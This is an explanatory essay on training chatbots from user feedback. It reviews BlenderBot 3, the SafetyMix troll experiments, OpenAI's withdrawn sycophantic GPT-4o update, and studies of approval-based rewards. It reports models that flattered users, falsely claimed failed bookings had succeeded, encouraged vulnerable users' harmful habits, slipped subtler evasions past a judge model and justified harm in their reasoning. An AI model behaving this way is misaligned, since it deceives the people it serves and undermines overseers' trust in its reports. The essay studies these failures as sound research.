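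If a language model without behavioural tuning politely declines to help a user take revenge on a driving examiner, it may be imitating ChatGPT replies in its training text. ChatGPT declines such requests because people demonstrated and ranked the behaviour they wanted. The scale argument would be right in one sense, because the new model would have learned to behave well by predicting text. But the behaviour would still come indirectly from those people's choices, even though the new model's developer labelled nothing.

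Older experiments are more informative because their training data contains less chatbot output. The web crawls in LLaMA's training data date from 2017 to 2020, so contamination can't explain why LIMA did so well with 1,000 examples. Meta says the pretraining data for Llama 2, one of the models in the URIAL experiments, stops in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Models could evidently learn considerate behaviour from ordinary human writing, before there were many assistants to copy, and people who trust in scale can fairly claim that much. But the Gopher models, from 2021, also avoid the contamination problem, and the larger ones returned more abuse than the smaller ones until somebody told them to be polite.

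A clean test would need a model of current size, pretrained only on unfiltered text from before late 2022. Researchers would then measure how it responds to friendly and hostile users, without giving it instructions or examples. Such a model would be expensive to train, and its training data would contain nothing from the past four years, so a company would have little commercial reason to build one.

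## BlenderBot 3: a public deployment with published measurements

Companies that run chatbots seldom publish what people type into them, so outsiders can rarely work out how a chatbot would behave if it copied its users. BlenderBot 3 is an exception. Meta put this chatbot on a public website in August 2022 to collect conversations for training later versions. Meta's researchers measured how the users and the chatbot behaved, tried several ways of learning from the results, and released much of the data.

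### A forerunner that learned from satisfied users

The idea goes back to an earlier project at the same company. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot", which collects its own training examples while it talks. After each message, a classifier estimates whether the user is satisfied. If so, the user's message becomes an example for the chatbot to imitate. If not, the chatbot apologises and asks what it should have said, and later training teaches it to predict such answers. Suppose the chatbot tells a user who has failed a driving test to take the bus forever, and the user writes "what are you talking about?" The chatbot would ask for a better reply, and the user might suggest "say you're sorry and ask what went wrong".

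Hancock and colleagues tested how often the chatbot could pick a person's actual reply from 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 examples of conversation between people, it succeeded 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised this to 39.7%. When the chatbot started with 131,000 human examples, the new examples raised its score only from 44.7% to 46.3%, and imitating satisfied users without asking for corrections added only 0.3 points. Training the chatbot on its own replies made it worse, even when the researchers kept only those that seemed to satisfy the user.

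This is fairly close to learning from raw interaction, but the classifier that judged satisfaction learned from 1,000 examples rated by paid workers. The users were also paid workers, told to chat naturally, and had little reason to attack the chatbot. The test also measured resemblance to a human reply, which may be rude.

### A chatbot that learns in batches

The largest version of BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion weights. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) built it from OPT-175B, a base model whose pretraining text included Reddit discussions, and fine-tuned it on about 20 public datasets. Many of these contain conversations that paid workers wrote to demonstrate a skill, such as showing empathy or recovering gracefully after an offensive remark. The chatbot could also search the internet and keep notes about the user.

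A separate safety classifier and a list of keywords checked each user message, and each reply before the user saw it. If the message or the reply looked unsafe, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject. The site was open to adults in the United States who accepted its terms. They could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs down they could choose a reason, such as "rude or inappropriate".

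The paper's subtitle describes an agent that "continually" learns, but according to a footnote, training takes place in large batches and the model doesn't update live. A hostile user therefore couldn't immediately change what other people saw. Shuster and colleagues cite Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do, and say that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations before studying its safety.

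They also tested their models without the outside filters. When the message was harmless, at least one of three detection tools flagged 5.0% of replies from a version with 3 billion weights and 1.1% from the largest. When the message was unsafe and deliberately hard to recognise, the tools flagged 21.7% of replies from the smaller version and 27.8% from the largest. The larger model did better with friendly users but worse with the most difficult hostile ones, much as DeepMind had found with Gopher. However, the two versions started from different pretrained models, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

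### How both sides behaved

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that the site collected over 353,000 conversations. Their experiments used 227,637 of these, collected between the launch and mid-November 2022. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. They describe the split as about 70% standard and 30% adversarial, although their counts work out at 74% and 26%. They acknowledge that the threshold is fairly arbitrary. At 1%, 47% of conversations would count as adversarial.

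Paid raters then judged a sample of about 13,000 messages, with three raters per message and the label decided by majority vote. They found 10.3% of the human messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the chatbot's. The figures were 4.8% and 0.6% in standard conversations, and 23.0% and 2.4% in adversarial ones. The chatbot's rate was therefore also higher in adversarial conversations, about four times as high as in standard ones, though it rose from a much lower level than the human rate.

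This comparison is unfair to people. The chatbot had curated training and a safety filter, while the users' messages were unfiltered and many users were probably testing the machine. Users' behaviour also depended on the setting. Before the public launch, Meta had attracted some early users with a small advertising campaign, and Xu and colleagues say that these users were much less adversarial. After the press coverage, many more people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive.

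### What copying the users would do

If a chatbot perfectly imitated the people in these conversations, 10.3% of its messages would be inappropriate, more than nine times BlenderBot 3's rate. BlenderBot 3 sent about 12 messages per conversation. With that many messages, the imitator would average more than one inappropriate message per conversation, while BlenderBot 3 averaged one every seven or eight conversations.

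Adversarial conversations supplied 29% of the human messages but about two thirds of the inappropriate ones. If a developer left out all of those conversations, the imitator would still be inappropriate 4.8% of the time, about eight times BlenderBot 3's rate in the same conversations. A more capable imitator that used the context could stay at about 4.8% with ordinary users, but its rate would rise to 23% with hostile ones.

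Copying users has worked in at least one public system. Xu and colleagues mention LIGHT, an earlier text adventure game from Meta, in which training on the players' side of the conversation brought large improvements. Players were scored on how well they played a character, and most of them behaved. The designers had built a game that rewarded the behaviour they wanted, though nobody had to label each message as polite. People who favour learning from raw interaction may be able to avoid much of the 10.3% if they are free to choose the setting, but this would require some curation before the first message.

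### Users' flags as a signal

Users' complaints in this data were rare and did not reliably identify bad replies. Raters checked all 2,272 of the chatbot's messages that users had flagged as inappropriate and judged 45.8% to be good. They also approved of 53.2% of the messages flagged as nonsensical and 38.4% of those flagged as off topic. Positive feedback was somewhat more informative. Raters approved of 89.7% of the messages users had liked, compared with 82.5% of those that had received no feedback.

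Trolls explain only a small part of this disagreement. The raters approved of 50.0% of the messages flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 44.0% of those flagged in standard ones, so they disagreed with ordinary users almost as often. The users weren't necessarily wrong, since the chatbot was speaking to them, and they may have found a reply hurtful for reasons that three strangers reading it later couldn't see.

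Users also failed to flag most of the messages that the raters would have objected to. If 1.1% of the chatbot's 2.76 million messages were inappropriate, that is about 30,000 messages. The raters thought only about 1,230 of the messages flagged as inappropriate were bad in any way, so users flagged at most about 4% of the inappropriate messages for that reason. Presumably many people ignored the others, enjoyed them or left the conversation.

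### From ratings to BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used the data to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Paid workers first rated nearly 23,000 messages written by people and by the chatbot. The researchers combined these ratings with about 94,000 thumbs up and down from users and several older datasets that people had labelled for safety. They then trained a reward model on the combined data to predict whether a reply was good or bad.

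Each paid rating was far more informative than each thumb from a user. In one comparison, a reward model trained on about 1,900 paid ratings was right 82.5% of the time, while one trained on about 79,000 thumbs was right 80.7% of the time. Raters apparently also supplied the correct answers for this test, which gave their labels an advantage. Removing users whose thumbs often disagreed with the model's predictions improved the thumbs data a little.

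The reward model could then label the chatbot's messages that nobody had rated. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to imitate the good ones with standard next-token prediction. For the bad ones they used the Cringe loss, which *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced to teach a language model what to avoid.

Suppose the reward model marks "maybe just take the bus forever lol" as bad. Training goes through the reply one token at a time. At the first token, "maybe", the method picks an alternative from the tokens the language model itself considers most likely, for instance "sorry". The model gives every token a score, from which it calculates the probabilities. If s⁻ is the score of the bad token and s⁺ the score of the alternative, the error is

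log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

If "maybe" has a score of 2 and "sorry" has a score of 1, the error is 1.31. Training changes the model's weights to reduce this error. If the scores become 0 and 2, the error falls to 0.13, and the model is less likely to begin with "maybe" in this context. The method multiplies this error by an adjustable factor and adds it to the ordinary error on good replies.

The model supplies the alternative to a bad reply, so nobody has to write a better one. The method therefore works only if the model can already produce reasonable alternatives, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge. The LIMA and URIAL experiments suggest that base models often can.

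In their own test, Adolphs and colleagues gave toxic comments to a small chatbot pretrained on Reddit, and a classifier rated 59.4% of its replies as safe. This rose to 94.5% after one round of training with the Cringe loss, and to 99.9% after the model had also learned from labels on its own new replies. The same classifier had supplied those labels, which makes the last figure less impressive, though a check with Perspective API also showed an improvement. Safe replies could still be strange. In response to one obscene comment, the chatbot said it was sorry the user felt that way, asked about pets and mentioned that it had a cat.

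Adolphs and colleagues write that larger models and more data have not solved problems such as toxicity. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it at large scale themselves. They also say that people online very commonly answer a toxic remark with another.

### Which part of the data helped

Xu and colleagues compared ways of using the deployment data by training versions of the chatbot with 3 billion weights each. The table gives the share of each version's replies that the reward model rated as good.

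| What the chatbot learned from, besides public datasets | Replies rated good |
|---|---|
| No deployment data | 82.9% |
| All the users' messages | 79.0% |
| All the chatbot's own messages | 84.2% |
| The chatbot's messages that users had given a thumbs up or down | 85.1% |
| The chatbot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained only on users' thumbs | 89.5% |
| The chatbot's messages, labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% |
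| The same, with a second round on its new replies | 94.5% |

Imitating all the users made the chatbot worse. The drop was only 3.9 points, but the chatbot was also learning from curated conversations, so imitating users alone would probably have caused a larger one. Bad behaviour may not explain the whole drop, since users ask questions and give orders, and a chatbot that copies them may do the same.

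The 89.5% is the most encouraging result here for learning from users without paid raters. A reward model trained only on users' thumbs did nearly as well as one also trained on the ratings and the safety datasets. Individual thumbs were noisy, but a model that learned the general pattern could apply it to millions of messages, which worked better than training on the thumbs directly. However, the chatbot's messages had already been through the safety filter. The full reward model also scored this test, so a chatbot could do well by learning that model's mistakes.

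Most of the improvement came from choosing good messages to imitate. When Xu and colleagues used only the good messages, the score was 90.3%, almost the same as when they also used the bad ones. The bad messages did bring the replies somewhat closer to answers that lab members had written.

For the full-sized model, Xu and colleagues used human raters instead, who judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and 0.4% to be inappropriate, against 1.3%. The sample came from 213 conversations whose context was safe, so the rates of inappropriate replies are based on only a few cases and don't show how the new version handled abuse. In 957 later conversations on the public site, BlenderBot 3x received more likes and fewer dislikes from users than BlenderBot 3. The quality of the replies clearly improved, and inappropriate replies probably became less common.

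By this stage at least seven kinds of curated signal had contributed to BlenderBot 3x, even without counting users' thumbs:

1. Conversations that paid workers had written for fine-tuning.
2. Datasets labelled for safety, which trained both the safety classifier and the reward model.
3. A list of keywords that blocked some replies on the public site.
4. Prepared messages for sensitive subjects such as self-harm.
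5. The nearly 23,000 new ratings.
6. Hand-written rules for spotting poor replies, such as repeated phrases.
7. A decision not to treat replies as good examples if they came from conversations with users who had produced unsafe material.

Xu and colleagues didn't train a large version without these signals, so their result can't show which were necessary. It does show that users' conversations can improve a chatbot after substantial curation, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that raw conversation is enough.

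### Safe replies had to come from somewhere

Improving the chatbot's replies did not necessarily make them safer. In the experiments with the smaller model, training on the reward model's labels raised the share of good replies from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell slightly, from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's labels reflected many things besides safety, and that it may have approved some unsafe replies.

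They then used the Cringe loss on replies that a safety classifier had identified as unsafe. This raised the share of safe replies in hostile conversations only to 64.8%. The chatbot also often became incoherent, and its share of good replies fell to 71.3%. They attribute this to the chatbot having learned what to avoid without seeing enough examples of what to say instead.

The researchers succeeded by writing replacements for the unsafe replies. They first replaced each one with a sentence saying that the subject seemed sensitive and suggesting another. This made 99.4% of replies safe in the most hostile conversations, but the chatbot started using the sentence everywhere, and only 39.7% of its replies were good. The researchers then varied the wording by naming the subject of the user's message, and used the Cringe loss to discourage these sentences in harmless conversations. With these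 changes, 99.6% of replies were safe in the most hostile conversations, and the share of good replies stayed at 90.4%.

These figures may overstate how well the method works, because a polite request to change the subject easily passes a safety classifier. Someone who mentions a racist attack they have suffered might find such a request dismissive. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that marking bad replies as bad will be enough, since this chatbot became safe in hostile conversations through a demonstration of what to say, even if the demonstration was only a template.

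### SafetyMix: learning from users who lie

BlenderBot 3's researchers expected some users to give false feedback on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a test of how much damage this does and how well a filter can limit it. In the test, a classifier learns to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using messages and labels from simulated users, half of whom are trolls.

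The trolls come in several types. An ordinary troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time. A master troll does the same with messages written to be hard to classify, such as abuse without swear words. A lazy troll often labels at random. A safe troll marks everything as safe, and an unsafe troll marks everything as unsafe. A gaslight troll supplies only hard-to-classify unsafe messages and marks them all as safe.

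A filter can look for suspicious labels one message at a time. It divides the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. It then removes any message whose user-supplied label differs from the prediction. Filtering by user instead counts these disagreements for each person and, if there are too many, discards everything that person supplied. This makes sense because trolls tend to reoffend, so eight odd labels out of ten suggest deliberate mislabelling more strongly than a single one, which may be a mistake.

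The filter that gave the lowest error for ordinary trolls discarded all messages from the worst users and removed suspicious messages from the rest. The table gives the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages, where guessing would give 50%.

| Users in the training data | No filter | Filter by user and message | Perfect removal of trolls' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful users only | 4% | 5% | 4% |
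| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Half master trolls | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Half safe trolls | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Half unsafe trolls | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 28% | 5% |

For five of the six kinds of troll, the filter removed at least half of the error without any information about which users were lying. This is good evidence that hostile users need not corrupt a system that learns from the public. However, the method depends on honest users, because the trolls' labels stand out only by comparison with theirs.

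### The gaslight troll

None of the filters Ju and colleagues tried reduced the 21% error rate caused by gaslight trolls. One method, which softens labels instead of removing messages, matched that rate. The others raised it to between 28% and 38%.

The likely reason is that the subtle abuse comes only from these trolls, who always label it safe. Honest users supply some correctly labelled unsafe messages, but mostly obvious ones, so a classifier trained on the data may learn that subtle abuse is safe. The filter that looked at one message at a time found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed came from honest users. But poor detection can't be the whole explanation, because filtering by user alone found 63% of the trolls' messages and removed none from honest users, yet produced the highest error of all.

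The gaslight case matters beyond the test because it resembles learning from raw conversation, where most people don't label their own messages. Ju and colleagues treat unlabelled messages as if they were all labelled "safe", and compare this to the gaslight case when the user is a troll. Training a chatbot to imitate conversation does much the same, so an abusive user can mislead it without mislabelling anything, as long as the abuse stays in the training data.

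The resemblance is only partial. Half of the simulated users were gaslight trolls who never sent a harmless message, whereas raters found about a tenth of the human messages to BlenderBot 3 inappropriate. Real conversations also contain objections that a capable model might learn from.

To find the trolls in real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, Ju and colleagues used an existing safety classifier rather than agreement within the data. They averaged its judgements over each user's messages, which identified bad messages better than judging each one separately, though the sample had only 527 messages from 81 conversations. The method again relied on curated data, because the classifier had been trained on labels that other people had supplied for earlier projects.

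The SafetyMix results may not apply to larger models, because they came from a classifier with 128 million weights and about 200 training messages. A current language model can already recognise much subtle abuse and might immediately reject a gaslight troll's labels. The experiment in which a model labelled chatbot replies without human examples makes this plausible. Somebody would still have to decide that the model's labels should override the users'.

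The simulated trolls also had a fixed strategy, while real ones can change theirs once they notice a filter. Ju and colleagues didn't study a chatbot that repeatedly talks to users and learns from the results, so their work doesn't show whether mistakes would grow or be corrected over several rounds. BlenderBot 3 is far behind current chatbots, so its failure rates are a poor guide to theirs. Some of the same researchers have since used much stronger models to study learning from users.

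## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: learning from users' approval

The trolls in the SafetyMix experiments gave false labels on purpose. Honest users pose a different problem, because people can sincerely like a reply that is bad for them or others. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has not suggested that those users were hostile.

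### Release and withdrawal

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, it might have told someone who blamed the examiner for a failed driving test that they were right to be furious.

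OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday 28 April it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

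### What had changed

GPT-4o had plenty of curated training. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

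The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to this mixture. It also changed how the model used its memory of each user and brought in fresher training data, among other things. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but doesn't explain what that signal was.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In what it called an early assessment, the company said that each may have contributed to the flattery, and that the thumbs data probably amplified it because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so generally. Neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs data is a plausible but unproven cause.

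It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs data was. The first post describes it as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the later one calls the April reward "additional". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used such a reward. He thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

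### What the tests had shown

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

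Users' approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering users, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. The testers judged the model by a standard that was at least partly independent of users' ratings. But it is easy to give the testers too much credit in hindsight, because they presumably have vague doubts about many models that turn out fine.

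Users also helped to expose the problem, as their feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend before it decided to withdraw the update. Users can explain what is wrong in a written complaint but not with a thumbs-down, which is one reason some recent methods learn from written replies instead of ratings.

### How approval turns into flattery

Users may give a reply a thumbs up because it is good or just because it pleases them. To help someone who keeps failing a driving test, a chatbot has to know something about driving and find out what they are doing wrong. Telling them that the examiner was unfair requires neither. Praising a bad poem or an unworkable business plan is similarly easy. If flattery is the easier way to win approval, training on approval will tend to make the model more flattering.

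Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this. Random mistakes, such as stray flags from BlenderBot 3's users, largely cancel out in a big enough sample, but a liking for agreement doesn't if many users share it. With more data, a reward model only learns to estimate that liking more precisely.

Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test again. The examiner had it in for me." The model could reply candidly, "Sorry, that's rotten. What did he mark you down for?" or flatteringly, "He obviously did. You're a great driver and you should complain." The developer's primary signal scores the candid reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.70. A reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.50 and 0.90.

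Now suppose that the developer gives the thumbs a weight of 10% in the total score and adds a memory to the model. The flattering reply can now mention that the user passed the theory test first time, which makes it seem more helpful and raises its score on the primary signal to 0.78.

| Version | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Thumbs only | 0.77 | 0.72 |
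| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Thumbs and memory | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one only when both changes are made, and training then makes the flattering reply more likely. These scores are invented, but they show how OpenAI could have tested each change separately, found nothing wrong and still released a model that flattered users.

### Simulated users with bad habits

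Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this mechanism in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers retrained the model to imitate its replies in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid replies like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

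The conversations took place in four settings:

- In therapy talk, a user described a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them.
- In booking assistance, a user wanted a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a low rating if the chatbot mentioned it.
- In action advice, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings.
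- In political questions, the user's wording revealed their opinions.

Harmful behaviour became much more common in all four settings, usually within a few rounds of training. In therapy talk, the chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. In booking assistance, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through. In action advice, it left out the risks of harmful activities, and in political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views. The researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights.

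Williams and colleagues set up users to reward bad advice, so it isn't surprising that the chatbot learned to please them. The researchers also concede that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. But they didn't show the chatbot how to manipulate anyone. Training only selected among replies that the chatbot happened to produce, and the chatbot's earlier safety training made most of the harmful ones unlikely at first. Even so, a few rounds undid much of that safety training.

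### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with gambling would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Most gave sensible ratings, but the rest, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged their harmful habits.

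Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Behaviour like this is hard to notice, because a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other clues. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with others. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were vulnerable, which made the pattern easier to learn.

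This is a problem for the argument that scale is enough. A model that reads context well can tell ordinary users from hostile ones, but here the chatbot used context to find people whose approval it could win by misleading them. A more capable model could presumably do this from subtler clues.

Williams and colleagues also point out that users and paid raters can both make mistakes, but a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its reply. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that raters generally share. With a user, it can draw on the whole conversation, and perhaps a memory of earlier ones. Replacing paid raters with users thus lets the model adapt its reply to the person giving the score.

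### Safety training and model judges

Williams and colleagues mixed existing datasets of safe and unsafe replies into the training data, expecting the extra safety training to help. Even when these datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. The added data improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had hardly detected the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

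The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the obviously harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned bad behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

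In booking assistance, the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions said that hiding errors from the user was deceptive, but it often missed this subtler evasion. A current model would probably be a better judge, but it would still need to catch nearly every way of earning an undeserved rating, because the ratings would keep rewarding any it missed.

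Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have helped either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. They caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

### Hearts from real users

Meta has tested the same idea on real people. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), based on expert annotators' judgements.

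The researchers assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness column below comes from pre-release tests that used the helpfulness reward model.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

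This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's account, because only the weight on hearts changed. The helpfulness score dropped by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' claim that the method can increase hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model for hearts tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were justified, because users seldom give refusals hearts.

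The word "bye" became more common because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished, and said it again when they wrote back. Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful than the version trained without them, and asked about half as many follow-up questions like "What did he mark you down for?"

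Han and colleagues don't report anything as bad as the manipulation in the simulations, such as encouraging a gambler. They also kept two curated rewards, with a combined weight at least three times the weight on hearts. But they mainly examined tone, helpfulness and safety scores, which might not reveal harm to a small group of users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where flattery could plausibly do more damage than in a reply to a request for a recipe.

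Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried those versions, so poor prediction doesn't seem to have been the main trouble. The rate of hearts did rise by 28%, but from a very low base. That was about 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 messages, so a small minority of reactions shaped how the chatbot spoke to everybody.

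### Training for engagement

Companies have a commercial interest in whether users come back, and Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who give them are more likely to stay. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. This doesn't show that loving a reply makes people return, because people who like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

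Return visits are also difficult to use directly as a reward. If somebody comes back after a week and 200 messages, it is hard to tell which message brought them back, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. Developers can more easily use engagement to choose between finished versions of a chatbot. OpenAI's A/B tests measured usage patterns, and XiaoIce's designers judged their versions by the length of conversations.

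People may talk to a chatbot often and at length because it is useful, or because they have come to depend on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who consulted Anthropic's chatbot Claude compulsively, sometimes for hundreds of messages, and asked it whether to shower or eat first. A system that counted only messages would rank these people among its best customers.

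### What people approved of in Claude

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a thumbs up more often than average. The pattern was similar across conversation topics.

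These are real ratings of recent models, so they fill an important gap left by the simulations. They don't show what Claude's users would have thought of a more careful reply, because they never saw one. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But if users generally noticed and disliked this kind of behaviour, we would expect fewer thumbs up, not more.

The ratings were different when a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Some people regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them, and told Claude "it wasn't me". Such conversations received far fewer thumbs up than average. But conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief received more than average, presumably because those people didn't think it was false.

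Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained with Anthropic-style methods to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies in which Claude takes over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were neither much better nor much worse in this respect than the average reply. The reward model therefore improved on users' raw approval, which seemed to favour replies that took over their judgement, but it is a weak safeguard. The test was rough, because the model used to classify the replies sometimes classified similar ones differently.

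### Asking again later

Defenders of user feedback can reply that developers have been asking for it at the wrong time. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it was revising its methods to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither of its posts includes results from this change.

There is some evidence for the idea from elsewhere. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction about what will happen next. Suppose that a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it has the resolution they need and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot makes the buyer 95% sure that it does, the purchase seems to be worth

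0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

whatever the television is really like. The chatbot can earn a higher rating just by making the buyer more confident. If the buyer gives the rating after unpacking the television, false confidence no longer helps.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the customer, chose a product and learned something about how the purchase had turned out before comparing the chatbot's performances. The researchers trained one chatbot on these delayed judgements and another on judgements made straight after the conversation. They then recruited 200 people to try the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. The participants rated the service immediately, and again after those who had bought a product learned whether it met their requirements.

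| Result with real participants | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on delayed judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, and only the later ratings showed that one had been misleading its customers. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can matter a great deal. Training on delayed judgements may also have had a small wider benefit. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate judgements scored 0.700, and the model trained on delayed judgements scored 0.667.

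Shopping is an unusually easy case, because the buyer eventually finds out whether the television has the right resolution. Someone who has wrongly blamed a driving examiner may never find out, and might rate the flattering chatbot even higher a month later. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs suggest that this danger is real. Delaying the rating also doesn't take the examiner's view into account.

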